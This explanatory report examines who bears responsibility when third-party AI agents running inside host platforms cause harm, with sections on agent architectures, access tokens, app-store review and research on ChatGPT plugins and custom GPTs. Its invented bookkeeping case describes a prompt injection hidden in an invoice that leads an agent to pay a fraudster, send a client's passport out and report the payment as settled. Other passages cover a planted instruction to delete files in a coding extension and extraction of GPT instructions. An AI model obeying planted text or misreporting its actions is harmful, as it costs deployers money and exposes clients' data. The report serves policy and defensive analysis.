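# Who answers for the safety of third-party AI agents running inside a host platform

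## What does it mean for an outside company's AI agent to run inside a platform?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and take actions in other systems. An ordinary chatbot only writes text, but an agent may send an email, change a customer's record or pay a bill. Many people now use agents through a product owned by someone other than the agent's maker. Outside firms can offer software inside OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Copilot assistant (which works in Word, Outlook and Teams) and Salesforce's customer management software. The company that owns the product is the host platform, or host. The outside company or person that makes and publishes the agent is the vendor. Customers find the agent in the host's directory, a catalogue much like a phone's app store.

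These directories have grown quickly. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), published on 29 September, announced that outside developers could launch their own software directly in ChatGPT and put the audience at 1.2 billion weekly users. CNA's *ChatGPT maker wants to be the App Store for AI* (2026) named Adobe as one of the firms that would be able to do so. Presumably far fewer people than that have installed an outside agent. Microsoft (2026) reported on 17 November that organisations had registered more than 50 million agents since May in Agent 365, its product for keeping track of agents, though that count includes all registered agents, whoever built them.

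### The parties

The host and vendor are not the only parties involved. The model provider is the company whose AI model does the agent's reasoning. The deployer is the organisation that installs the agent and uses it in its own work, and the user is the person who gives the agent its task. An outsider who never installed or used the agent may also be harmed, such as a client, a supplier, or a stranger whose data was stored in the wrong folder.

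One company or person can hold several of these roles. When Claude looks up a shop's records through software that the e-commerce company Shopify runs, Anthropic is both host and model provider, and Shopify is the vendor. A self-employed plumber who installs an agent is both deployer and user. In other cases different parties hold the roles, and the deployer may not know which company supplied the model.

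The split matters because each party knows different things about the agent. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, map the market for agents and find that most sellers either buy a model from a separate provider or build on an open-source one. They argue that sellers cannot foresee every use customers will make of an agent, while customers may be poorly placed to spot its defects and unable to change how it works. A host adds another company to that chain, and it can see some things that neither the seller nor the customer can.

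### Four arrangements

An agent described as running "inside" ChatGPT or Teams appears in the host's window, but it may run on the host's computers, the vendor's, or partly on each. Most agents in the directories use one of four arrangements.

**The host's own model calls a vendor's tool.** A tool is a single operation, such as "find an invoice", that the vendor makes available on a server. The connection often follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside tools and data. The host's model decides when to use the tool and what to send. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Plugin architecture*, the vendor can update the server's behaviour independently and observe the requests sent to it. The vendor may not see the conversation that led to a request.

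A plugin can change after the platform approves it. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, the company scans each listed server daily, and eligible changes go live once they pass automated checks, without a new submission. If a check flags a change to an existing tool, the earlier approved description stays in use. But the vendor still runs the program behind that description and can rewrite the program without changing the description.

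**The host's agent loads a vendor's skill.** A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent reads and follows. A bookkeeping skill might explain how to match bills to purchase orders. The host's agent does the work, so the vendor ordinarily sees none of it. When a vendor changes a skill that it submitted to OpenAI in a package, OpenAI requires a new upload, which goes through its own checks. Anthropic has a person review each new listing in its directory and runs an automated security scan on every version. Customers then receive updates automatically, with "nothing to accept". A user can usually switch off or remove the package that contains the skill, unless the employer has made it compulsory. Some packages also include code that runs on the user's own computer, so a package listed in the host's directory may not run entirely on the host's machines.

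The vendor's agent runs on the host's computers. In Microsoft's version, called a declarative agent, the vendor defines the agent's purpose by supplying instructions, data sources and permitted actions, and the agent runs on Copilot's own model and systems, which Microsoft controls. Microsoft describes this as managed hosting with built-in governance and security.

**The vendor's agent runs elsewhere, and the user reaches it through the host.** Microsoft calls this a custom engine agent. The vendor can choose its own model and write its own orchestration, the software that decides which step comes next. Microsoft warns builders that they must then manage orchestration, logic and governance themselves. Even if the vendor rents computers from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, the vendor still runs the agent.

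Microsoft's *Introduction to agents* tells designers that its two types of agent feel similar to users and follow nearly identical interaction patterns, and that a key difference is who controls the underlying infrastructure. An employee who types a request into Teams therefore has little way of knowing whose computers will handle it.

The table shows what follows from where the software runs. "See" means that a party is technically able to see something, not that anyone keeps a record or reads it. The details can vary with each host's settings and contracts.

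| Arrangement | Who can see the agent's actions | Who can change it after approval | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host's model calls a vendor's tool | Host sees the conversation and the calls; vendor sees requests to its server | Vendor changes the server; host can hold back new tool descriptions | Host, deployer or user can disconnect it; vendor can shut down the server |
| Host's agent loads a vendor's skill | Host; ordinarily not the vendor | Vendor, by issuing a new version that passes the host's checks | Host or deployer; usually the user |
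| Vendor's agent runs on the host's computers | Host sees each step; vendor sees only calls to its own services and what the host passes on | Vendor changes the instructions; host changes the model and machinery | Host; deployer can remove it |
| Vendor's agent runs elsewhere | Vendor sees each step; host sees the messages that pass through its product | Vendor, including the choice of model | Vendor can halt it; host and deployer can only cut it off |

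A host can remove an agent from its directory without stopping it. The agent can continue a job it has already started as long as it still has access to the customer's accounts, and its vendor may also offer it through other products.

The boundaries between the rows are also shifting. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026), dated 24 November, announced a public test of skills that come straight from a vendor's server and update along with it. These skills can include step-by-step playbooks for one customer's account, in which case a reviewer may never have read the text that customer's agent follows. The release also lets servers take on long-running work, ask for input and, soon, exchange files. Anthropic compares this to working with another agent. A product listed as a tool may therefore come to behave much like a vendor's agent that runs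 elsewhere.

### Access tokens and prompt injection

An agent cannot act in a firm's email or bank account until someone grants it access. Typically the user signs in to the outside service, then reviews and approves a list of permissions. The service then issues an access token, a digital key that lets other software act in the account without the password. OpenAI states in its customer help page, *Plugins in ChatGPT*, that an add-on cannot use a connected app to reach content beyond the permissions granted to that connection.

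An access token does limit the kinds of action an agent can take, but not how the agent uses them. If a token permits the agent to send email, the email service will send whatever the agent writes to whomever it chooses. Withdrawing access also does not undo what the agent has already done. OpenAI warns users of the plugin for Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, that disconnecting it does not cancel a trade they have already submitted.

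Prompt injection turns that access against its owner. The attacker hides text in a document, message or tool description, and the AI model treats it as instructions. The text may be white letters on a white page, which a person would not notice but the model can easily read. A conventional accounting program is hard to fool this way because it treats the words on an invoice as data and takes its commands from elsewhere. A language model receives the user's request, the vendor's instructions and the contents of the invoice together as text, and has to infer which parts to follow. Developers can train a model to resist instructions found in documents, but training doesn't guarantee that it will.

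The attacker only has to send a document that the agent will open, with no need to steal a password or break into anything. The damage then depends largely on what the agent's tokens allow and whether someone has to approve its actions first. OpenAI's rules for vendors, *Plugins*, requires them to label any action that sends data out, such as an email or a file upload, so that ChatGPT can ask the user to confirm it.

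### The bookkeeping example

The following case is invented, and it will serve for the whole of the report.

A twelve-person firm manages rental property for its clients. The owner wants the staff to spend less time on bills and finds a bookkeeping agent in a host's directory. The host reviewed the agent before listing it. The owner installs it and connects the firm's email, shared files and payment account, each with an access token. The purchase is ordinary. Anthropic's *Connectors and plugins*, the catalogue for Claude, includes a test version of a link to Intuit's QuickBooks that sorts bank transactions, reconciles accounts and sends invoices. Paying bills goes further, and even a single host's documents can be unclear about whether agents may do it. OpenAI's rules for vendors prohibit money transfers and investment trades, yet its help page has instructions for customers with a pending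 Coinbase trade. The host in the example allows payments.

Three weeks later, an employee asks the agent to deal with the week's invoices. One appears to come from a building contractor and contains a hidden paragraph in white type. The paragraph claims an overdue balance of $40,000, gives a bank account number, and tells the agent to send a certain client's file to an email address "for verification". The agent pays the $40,000 and sends the file, which contains the client's home address, bank details and a copy of their passport. In its summary that evening, the agent lists the payment as a settled bill. The firm discovers the fraud nine days later, when the real contractor denies sending the invoice and the money is already gone.

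*If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties* (Bouzoukas, 2026) describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a finance team installs an add-on advertised as reconciling invoices and a confidential attachment ends up outside the company. That add-on is malicious or badly designed, whereas the vendor in the bookkeeping example is honest and the attack comes through incoming mail.

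The firm has lost $40,000. The client has lost control of personal documents and may not have known that the firm used an agent. Whoever wrote the hidden text is clearly at fault but will probably never be found, so the firm and the client will look for someone else to hold responsible. The host reviewed the agent, listed it and gave the firm a way to reach it. The vendor designed the agent and decided how it should treat the documents it reads. The model provider, a separate company in this example, supplied the model that treated an invoice as an instruction. The firm, as deployer, chose the agent and gave it access to both money and files. It is a victim of the payment, but the client might sue it over the documents. The employee asked for a routine job and did not check the result.

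Three facts are left unspecified because the answer may depend on them: which of the four arrangements the agent used, whether the employee was asked on screen to approve the payment, and which country the firm does business in.

### Three meanings of "answer for"

The question of who answers for this loss is really at least three questions, and a different party may be responsible in each case.

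One question is who should have prevented it. The host and the vendor could each have tested the agent with hostile documents before it was listed. The model provider could have trained the model to resist such text, the firm could have not given the agent the power to make payments, and the employee could have looked at the invoices. With so many possible safeguards, each party may be tempted to rely on the others'. OpenAI, for instance, gives some plugins a "Verified" badge after reviewing their quality, reliability and usefulness, but tells business customers that the badge does not replace their own privacy, security or vendor review.

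Another question is who must stop the agent and explain what it did. Bouzoukas argues that a marketplace should be able to establish from its own records what ran, what access it had, what it changed and when it was stopped. For the bookkeeping agent, the evidence may be split between companies, with the payment service holding a record of the transfer and the email provider holding the message. The most important step is the one in which the model read the invoice and treated part of it as an order. If either company kept a record of that step, it would be the host if the agent ran on the host's computers, and the vendor if it ran elsewhere. Yet another company may have to correct the mistake. OpenAI tells Coinbase users that its support staff cannot cancel or reverse a transaction, and sends them to Coinbase.

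The last is who pays. Law and contract decide that, and the party that pays is not always the one that could have prevented the harm. A vendor may have agreed to cover a customer's losses (an indemnity) even if it took every reasonable care. A host that could have caught the weakness in review may have excluded its liability in the terms the firm accepted on installation. The firm may owe the client compensation for a disclosure that nobody in the office could have foreseen. The client has a contract only with the firm, so any claim against the host, the vendor or the model provider, whether for records or for money, must rest on some other legal ground.

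## What have app stores shown about reviewing outside software?

The host in the bookkeeping example reviewed the agent before listing it, which probably reassured the firm's owner. Phone app stores have a long record of what such a review can achieve. Apple has reviewed outside software since it opened the App Store in 2008, and Google does the same for Android phones through Google Play. Both companies combine review, in which a person or a program judges whether an app is acceptable, with technical limits that the phone imposes on every app.

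### How an app gets onto a phone

Apple verifies the real-world identity of each developer, whether a person or a business, before issuing the certificate they need to submit apps, according to Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*. Google also verifies developers, and Google (2016) described an internal system that examines a developer's account history, billing details and device, with staff following up anything suspicious. These checks deter people who don't want to be found and give an injured customer the developer's name, but they reveal little about the app itself.

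When the developer then submits the app, Apple's *App Review Guidelines* require a working login and that any remote server the app depends on be running, so that the reviewer can see the whole product. Apple scans the app for malware, and people check it against rules on content, privacy, payments and honest description. Apple forbids hidden or dormant features. An app that requests personal data must also include a short text telling the user why. According to Apple's *App Review*, 90% of submissions are reviewed in under 24 hours. Apple handled 9.1 million submissions in 2025, or about 25,000 a day, so a reviewer presumably cannot spend long on most of them.

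Google described a mostly automated review process in 2016. A program inspected each app's code and ran the app to observe its behavior, and a human analyst looked only at apps the program flagged. Google now says it runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app, repeats checks after publication, and uses generative AI models to help its human reviewers. Apple reviews updates as well as new apps, and rejected nearly 800,000 updates in 2025.

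All of this review depends on someone or something noticing a problem, but code signing does not. An iPhone runs only programs that carry a valid signature from an Apple-issued certificate, which ties the program to a known developer and shows that nobody has altered it since it was signed. This makes it hard for a developer to get one program approved and then run another in its place, though it is no evidence that the program is harmless.

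The phone also confines each app to a "sandbox". Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS* says this prevents an app from accessing files that other apps have stored. To access anything more, an app must use services that the operating system provides. Some powers also require an entitlement, a permission that is part of the signed app and that the app cannot change later. If a reviewer misses a malicious calculator app, the sandbox should still stop it from opening a banking app's files.

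Permission prompts are only partly a technical limit. The system withholds the photos or the contact list until the user agrees, but the user decides based on the developer's own explanation. Once the user has agreed, the phone cannot detect whether the app misuses the photos.

The last step is removal. Taking an app out of the store stops new installations but leaves existing copies in place, so Google also runs Play Protect on users' phones. According to Google's *On-device protections*, it scans each device once a day, deletes the most harmful apps and disables less serious ones, which the user can switch back on. Detection requires judgement here too, but Play Protect can act on apps that people installed months ago. Apple can also stop some software from starting. In one month in 2026, it did so, or prevented installation, 2.9 million times for illicit apps that came from neither the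 App Store nor another marketplace it had approved.

### What the published figures count

Apple has published yearly App Store statistics since 2023 as part of its 2021 settlement of a lawsuit by developers, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares 2024 App Store Data* (2025). The table compares Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* and Google's figures for 2025 with the figures for 2024. The 2024 figures come from the MacRumors article, AppleInsider's *Millions of apps were denied by Apple in 2024 amid fraud crackdown* and Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers*.

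| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple: submissions reviewed | 7.7 million | 9.1 million |
| Apple: submissions rejected | 1.93 million | 2.09 million |
| Apple: apps removed from the store | 82,509 | 166,899 |
| Apple: developer accounts closed | 146,747 | 193,035 |
| Google: apps blocked before publication | 2.36 million | 1.75 million |
| Google: developer accounts banned | 158,000 | 80,000 |

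Many of these decisions had little to do with danger. Apple made about 1.35 million of its 2025 rejections under its "performance" rules, which cover crashes and unfinished apps as well as some security matters, and it later approved 387,087 submissions that it had first rejected. It removed 72,271 apps in a clean-up of outdated software and 90,608 for fraud. The figures most relevant to this report are the 443,000 submissions Apple rejected for privacy violations and the 22,000 it rejected for hidden or undocumented features. Apple also highlights the $2.2 billion in fraudulent transactions it stopped, but that figure mostly measures payment security, including the use of stolen credit cards, and is little evidence of how well Apple reviews apps.

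None of these totals includes the harmful apps that got through, so a rise or fall is hard to interpret. Google banned 333,000 developer accounts in 2023 and 80,000 in 2025. Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps* reports that Google attributes the drop in blocked apps to deterrence, with fewer people trying to publish bad ones. That may well be right, but the count would also fall if attackers had become better at disguising their apps. Apple's rejections rose over the last year, and Apple also presents its total as evidence of protection.

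One of Apple's figures partly shows what review misses. Apple's May summary, *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026), reports that in 2025 the company removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as ordinary games or utilities before their developers altered them to commit financial fraud. That number equals about 2.7% of the 2.17 million apps in the store. It includes only the apps Apple found, and Apple doesn't say how long they stayed available or how much money users lost.

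Wrongful removals are also hard to measure. Developers appealed 26,305 removals in 2025, and Apple restored 423 apps, or 1.6%. Apple says the rate is low because most of the apps were illegal or fraudulent. But Apple decides the appeals itself, so the rate is not conclusive evidence of how often it removes honest developers' apps.

### What got through

Outside researchers and journalists supply most of the evidence of review failures. The Hacker News' *Commercial iPhone Spyware UltraMob Went Undetected on Apple's App Store* (2026) reported that in December 2026 Apple removed UltraMob, commercial spyware that had spent six months in the App Store disguised as a support app and targeted iPhone users in Italy. The same month, Fadilpašić's *Experts warn Microsoft Store infiltrated by fake 2FA and AI apps* (2026) described four malicious apps in Microsoft's store. McAfee's *Uncovering a Large-Scale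 Fake Apps Adware Campaign on Google Play* (2026) linked more than 1,900 apps to a single adware scheme.

Some developers build their apps to get past a reviewer. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports on a network of more than 400 apps and websites that make fake nude pictures of people. The apps looked like innocent tools in the store and revealed another interface after installation, so a reviewer who opened one may have seen only a photo editor. The sandbox didn't prevent the harm either, because the apps could do it with a picture that the user willingly supplied.

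Browser extensions are more like agents than apps are. They are small programs that run inside a browser such as Google's Chrome or Microsoft's Edge, and with the right permissions they can read pages where the user is already signed in. *Researchers Uncover 319 Chrome Extensions Hijacking Search Traffic* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that one group of extensions had been installed 13.4 million times. Those extensions sent people's searches through servers controlled by their operators, who earned money from the traffic.

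An extension can also be safe at first and become harmful later. Zanki (2026), in *19 Chrome and Edge Extensions Deliver a Wallet Drainer and Credential-Stealing Payloads*, a report for the security firm Socket, identified 18 Chrome extensions and one Edge extension that stole passwords and cryptocurrency. According to a German summary, Sakis Tech (2026), *19 Chrome- und Edge-Erweiterungen mit Malware verseucht*, the attackers built 14 of them themselves, with names suggesting price trackers and website statistics. They bought the other five from the original developers and then added the harmful code in an update, so a user who carefully examined one of these five before the update would have found nothing wrong. One of the five, which lets people copy text from pages that block copying, had about 70,000 installations in Chrome and another 10,000 in Edge.

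The browser extension ModHeader shows how little users can learn from watching what a program does. It has more than 1.6 million downloads across Chrome and Edge. Security researchers found that version 7.0.18 contained hidden code for collecting the names of the websites a person visited and sending them off once a day. According to SC Media's *Malicious ModHeader extension pulled from Chrome and Edge stores* (2026), collection was off by default, but the code, the encryption key and the upload schedule were already in place. Google and Microsoft removed the extension from their stores, but people who had already installed it remained at risk until they or their employers deleted it.

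Code editors, the programs in which people write software, have their own extension stores. In July 2025 an outsider slipped instructions into an update of Amazon's Q Developer extension for Microsoft's Visual Studio Code, directing the AI assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon said that a coding error kept the instructions from running. Much of the attack was in plain English, which a scanner built to recognise malicious code could easily miss.

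These cases cannot show the stores' true failure rate either, because researchers tend to find harmful extensions in groups, by following clues that the attackers left. They found the Socket group partly through an abbreviation that recurred in the names of the code it downloaded, and traced the same abbreviation back to February 2024. An attacker who publishes a single extension and reuses nothing is much harder to find. Measuring the true rate would require someone to examine a random sample of what the stores offer, or to submit harmful software on purpose and count how much the stores accept.

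Review still seems worth having. In 2025, Google's scans found more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play, while Google blocked 1.75 million apps from the store for rule violations of any kind. The two counts measure different things, so the gap proves little by itself, but it is what one would expect if many attackers avoided stores that review apps.

### Comparing an app with an agent

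Apps, like agents, can change after approval. Many depend on remote servers, and the 59,000 that Apple removed had changed after review. But Apple's guidelines require an app to be self-contained and forbid it to download code that introduces or changes features, so Apple can treat such a change as a violation and remove the app. An agent, by contrast, is normally expected to act in ways that nobody fixed in advance. A customer buys a bookkeeping agent so that it can work out what to do with invoices that neither the vendor nor the reviewer has seen.

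In March 2026, Apple began blocking updates to some "vibe coding" apps, which let people build software by describing what they want, because the apps broke its rule against running code that changes how an app works. By May, the company was designing a way to allow apps that contain agents while keeping its security and privacy standards, according to MacRumors' *Apple Working on Plan to Allow AI Agent Apps* (2026).

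An agent's behaviour can change after approval because of changes to the model, the program on the vendor's server, or the text the agent reads. If the host or the model provider replaces the model, earlier test results may no longer apply, even though the vendor has changed nothing. In the bookkeeping example, nobody changed the software. A reviewer could have read every line of it and approved it correctly, and the agent would still have paid $40,000 three weeks later because of an invoice that did not exist at the time of the review.

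A reviewer can try to anticipate this by testing the agent with hostile documents, but the tests can only estimate how often it fails, not prove that it is safe. If an agent resists all of 100 hostile invoices, its true failure rate could still be about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, because an agent with that failure rate would pass 100 such tests in a row about one time in twenty. A criminal who sends one invoice to each of a thousand firms could then collect from as many as thirty. The calculation also assumes that the criminal's invoices resemble the ones in the test, whereas a real attacker would try to write something the testers hadn't thought of.

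Signing and sandboxing carry over only in part from app stores to agents. A host can sign a skill's files, so that customers know who wrote them and that nobody has tampered with them, and it can run any code they contain in a closed environment. Neither measure covers a program on the vendor's server. More fundamentally, a sandbox protects a phone by keeping each app out of the others' data, but the firm installed its agent to carry information between its email, files and payment account.

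The practice of limiting access transfers better to agents. Apple tells developers to request only the data that an app's main function needs and, where possible, to let users select particular photos instead of opening the whole library. Google reports that it stopped more than 255,000 apps in 2025 from getting excessive access to sensitive data. The bookkeeping agent could have received only the week's invoices, with permission to prepare payments but not send them. The hidden paragraph would then have produced a suspicious draft payment, and the agent would have had no access to the client's passport. The drawback is that someone in the office has to hand over the invoices and release the payments, which takes up time the owner bought the agent to save.

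Hosts could also check the identity of agent vendors. These checks work against dishonest vendors, and the vendor in the example was not dishonest, so they would help the firm only afterwards, when it needs to know whom to write to. For banking and other highly regulated services, Apple also wants the app to come from the legal entity that provides the service, not from an individual developer. A host could ask the same of agents that move money. The five extensions that changed hands suggest that hosts should also repeat the check whenever a product gets a new owner, because customers chose to trust the previous owner.

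Apple's guidelines include a rule for apps that, like agent hosts, offer outside software. An app may offer chatbots, plug-ins and small web-based programs that are not part of the package Apple reviewed, but its developer is then "responsible for all such software offered in your app". The developer must provide an index of that software and get the user's explicit consent each time before sharing data with any of it. Read literally, this makes a company that offers outside plug-ins inside its iPhone app answerable to Apple for all of them. But the stated penalty is rejection of the app, and the rule includes nothing about compensating a customer who loses money.

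Fast removal may be the only advantage an agent host has over a phone maker. When the host's own model calls a vendor's tool, the host can cut the connection for every customer at once, without reaching millions of separate devices. But the host must first learn of the problem, which took six months with UltraMob and might take as long with an agent that misbehaves only when it reads a certain kind of document. If the vendor runs the agent elsewhere, the firm must also withdraw the access tokens. In the example, nobody noticed for nine days, and by then even a perfect removal system could only have prevented the next payment.

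## What happened with ChatGPT plugins and the GPT Store?

OpenAI has opened ChatGPT to outside software several times since 2023. It began with plugins, replaced them with custom GPTs, later added apps, and in 2026 reused the name "plugin" for a different product. OpenAI reviewed each of the original plugins before listing it, but warned that it might not review GPTs at all. Researchers found serious problems in both the original plugins and GPTs.

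### The first plugins

OpenAI announced plugins on 23 March 2023. They let ChatGPT look up information or take actions through an outside company's service during a conversation. According to Thurrott (2023), OpenAI at first gave access to only a few developers and paying subscribers, saying it wanted to study real-world use and safety. Plugins were quick to build. *I built a ChatGPT plugin to answer questions about data* (Willison, 2023) described a home-made one the day after the announcement.

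A plugin consisted of two text files and a server. The first file, the manifest, contained the plugin's name, its sign-in method, a link to a privacy policy and two descriptions of what it did, one for people and one for the model. The second file, the interface description, listed the operations the server offered and the data each one needed. The travel site Kayak, for example, listed a flight search with a field for the place of departure.

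When a user switched a plugin on, ChatGPT loaded the plugin's description for the model and its list of operations into the conversation. If the user then asked for a flight, the model judged from the description whether the plugin was relevant, chose an operation, filled in the fields and sent the request. The vendor's server replied, and the model reworded the reply for the user. A user could have three plugins on at once (Rickard, 2023, *The ChatGPT Plugin Specification*). The user could name the plugin they wanted but didn't have to, so the host's model often chose the vendor.

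OpenAI required plugins to use encrypted connections, and required sign-in for any plugin that acted on a user's behalf. Vendors also had to build their own confirmation step for requests that might change a user's data. OpenAI said it would remove plugins that changed after approval. Fang, who submitted a plugin for the podcast service Listen Notes, waited about two days for a decision. OpenAI rejected the plugin because its description did not end with punctuation, then approved it within two hours of Fang adding a full stop.

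### What researchers found in the plugin store

Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023), in *LLM Platform Security*, examined the 268 plugins in OpenAI's store on 6 June 2023 and a few later ones. They used a program to download the plugins' manifests and interface descriptions, read them by hand, then installed and tried out the plugins that looked risky. They found 35 plugins that could harvest users' data, 27 that could help someone take over a user's account with another service, and 12 that could capture requests meant for a different plugin.

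Those figures count what the plugins made possible, not actual attacks, and the researchers note that bugs or careless design could explain many of them. The researchers did not submit a harmful plugin because they feared hurting users, so the study doesn't measure how many harmful plugins OpenAI would have caught. They reported that OpenAI had assigned a single reviewer to all published plugins.

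Users could not always tell whose product they were using. The store listed two plugins called Upskillr with the same code, one from upskillr.ai and the other from an apparently unrelated website. The second one's server did not respond, and the researchers could not establish whether its owner meant any harm. They also switched on two plugins that sold goods from the beauty retailer Tira, one run by Tira and one by an outside shopping service, Jio. When they asked to shop from Tira, ChatGPT sent the request to Jio. Another time, they asked for shoes, and ChatGPT offered products under Tira's name with broken links. Tira very likely sold no shoes, and the model had probably invented the products, although a fault in the plugin could also explain them.

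A vendor's plugin description could also change how ChatGPT behaved outside that plugin, because the descriptions of all active plugins were in the same conversation. The vendor of AMZPRO, a plugin for writing Amazon product listings, wrote in its description that ChatGPT should always reply in English. With AMZPRO switched on, ChatGPT answered an Urdu question in English even though the user had not asked to use the plugin. Expedia's description directed ChatGPT to use its plugin for any travel question. When the researchers installed it alongside two competitors, ChatGPT sent travel questions to Expedia without asking which plugin they preferred.

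OpenAI's reviewer could read these descriptions, but the program that handled the user's data ran on the vendor's server. PDF Exporter, which turned conversations into PDFs, promised in its privacy policy not to collect personal information. In the researchers' test, ChatGPT sent it a conversation that included login details. Only the vendor could know whether its server kept them. Iqbal and colleagues suggested that hosts run the vendors' code themselves, as phone and web platforms often do, so that they can review every update.

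The vendor was not always at fault. The vendor of a plugin called Magic had tried to limit the data it received by writing that ChatGPT did not need to ask for a user's name or email address. The researchers mentioned a name, email address, date of birth and health problems earlier in the conversation, then asked ChatGPT to arrange a trip. The host's model still passed all of these details to Magic.

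OpenAI also listed plugins that broke its published rules. One charged users money, and another put instructions for ChatGPT in its server's replies, which is how many prompt injections work. OpenAI enforced minor rules inconsistently too. It had rejected Fang's submission over a full stop, but it listed a plugin whose description misspelled "this" and "occurrence".

Iqbal and colleagues told OpenAI about their findings before publishing them. OpenAI thanked them but concluded that the issues posed no security risk to the platform, and referred them to a separate form for problems with the model. The researchers replied that users and plugins were at risk too. At least one vendor had also reported a problem that only OpenAI could fix, but OpenAI did not fix it. The security researcher Johann Rehberger separately warned that a malicious website could use plugins to reach private data. According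 to Analytics India Magazine, OpenAI had introduced warnings that told users to be careful about which plugins they trusted. This approach left much of the checking to users, who were the least able to do it.

OpenAI gave user feedback and the popularity of custom GPTs, not safety, as its reasons for ending plugins, according to the closing notice quoted by KnowTechie. Gizmodo reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said plugins lacked "product market fit", meaning that too few people wanted them. OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations on 19 March 2024 and ended existing ones on 9 April. In a forum thread, *Are plugins no longer available?*, a developer who built plugins for clients complained that OpenAI was closing the old store before the new one was ready.

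### The GPT Store

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a vendor has set up for a particular purpose. The vendor writes instructions in ordinary language and can add reference files and built-in tools such as web browsing. OpenAI introduced GPTs in November 2023 and opened the GPT Store in January 2024. Making a GPT required no programming, so almost anyone could become a vendor.

Some GPTs also contained Actions, which connected them to outside servers much as plugins had. OpenAI said that GPTs now had "full feature parity" with plugins, according to Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins*. But there were far more GPTs to review. The plugin store had little more than 1,000 plugins when OpenAI decided to close it. In *GPTRACKER*, Shen, Shen and colleagues used an automated system to collect 755,297 GPTs from the official store, too many for any team of human reviewers to examine carefully.

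The most detailed evidence on data collection comes from Wu, Jaff and colleagues (2024), in *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems*. In May 2024 they gathered about 119,000 GPTs and the 4,592 Actions they used. Nearly all the GPTs came from unofficial lists because OpenAI offered no way to download its catalogue, so the sample was not random. Only the 4.6% of GPTs with Actions could send a user's data directly to an outside company.

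Each Action came with a written specification, so the researchers could learn what data it requested without running it. Three people labelled 1,000 of the data descriptions by hand, and OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted the rest into 145 types. The reviewers then checked a further random sample of 2,013 and judged about 92% of the labels correct.

OpenAI prohibited GPTs from collecting passwords and other login credentials, but roughly 500 GPTs requested them. These were 9.1% of the GPTs with Actions and 0.4% of all the GPTs the researchers collected. Most of the requests were for API keys, the codes that programs use to sign in to a service, and only 0.7% of GPTs with Actions requested passwords. Vendors made these requests openly in specifications that OpenAI held, so a simple automated search could have found many of them.

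Privacy policies were little help to users. Wu and colleagues used a language model to compare each Action's policy with the data the Action requested. They report that only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed all the data they collected, though nearly half clearly disclosed more than half of what they collected.

GPTs also made it harder to know who received the data. About 83% of the Actions came from a company other than the GPT's own vendor. One GPT, Healthy Chef, suggested recipes based on the ingredients a user had at home. It used one Action to find recipes and another that sent the user's entire request, including any health problems mentioned in it, to an advertising company the user had probably never heard of. Two Actions, one of them from the automation company Zapier, could load more Actions while the GPT was running, so a list of the GPT's suppliers could become outdated during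 a single conversation.

OpenAI does not seem to have looked very hard for violations. Wu and colleagues cite cases in which it removed offending GPTs only after someone had publicized them. OpenAI also dropped its restriction on advertising in GPTs. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) found that searching the store for "girlfriend" returned several GPTs designed for romantic companionship, which OpenAI had banned.

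Vendors also had reason to worry, because a GPT's instructions were often most of what they had created, and any user could try to extract them. *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025) tested a random sample of 10,000 GPTs across three levels of popularity. A program opened each one in a browser, entered a prompt designed to extract its instructions and saved the answer for a second AI model to analyse. A person could do the same by hand in a minute or two and then publish a copy of the GPT under a similar name. In a broader analysis of GPTs, *A Systematic Threat Modeling of LLM Applications* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) identified 26 possible attack methods and confirmed 19 of them, at least partly, in real-world settings.

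### From apps back to plugins

OpenAI returned to reviewing products in advance when it introduced apps in October 2025, starting with seven partners, including Spotify and Booking.com. An app connects ChatGPT to a vendor's server through MCP and can display buttons, maps and other controls in the conversation. On 17 December 2025, OpenAI invited all developers to submit apps, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that the company would review each one before listing it.

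OpenAI revived the word "plugin" in March 2026, first in Codex, its programming assistant. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI introduces plugins for its Codex programming assistant* (2026), Anthropic had released a similar feature for its programming tool, Claude Code, about five months earlier. In July, OpenAI combined Codex and ChatGPT in one desktop product, and the apps directory became the plugin directory. A plugin is now a package that can contain skills, apps or both.

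| Scheme | Period | What the vendor supplied | Who could publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugins (old) | March 2023 to April 2024 | Two text files and a server | Developers, after review |
| Custom GPTs | November 2023 to December 2026, with some exceptions | Instructions, sometimes with files and Actions | Almost anyone |
| Apps | From October 2025; now also part of plugins | An MCP server, often with on-screen controls | Seven partners, then verified developers after review |
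| Plugins (new) | From March 2026 | Skills, apps or both | Verified developers, after review |

OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs. By August 2026, people with personal accounts could no longer create them, and OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date, with February 2027 for some organisations. Vendors can move a GPT's instructions into a new plugin, but according to the software company Pickaxe, they must separately rebuild any custom Actions, which connect the GPT to outside servers.

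The newer design deals best with the problem of identity. OpenAI now verifies everyone who submits a plugin, and it refuses products that are mainly unofficial connectors to another company's service. Those rules should stop a second Upskillr, and probably a shop like Jio unless it had Tira's permission. OpenAI also promises in *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) to show users what types of data the vendor may receive before they connect an app. This notice would not reveal any company that the vendor later sends the data to from its own server.

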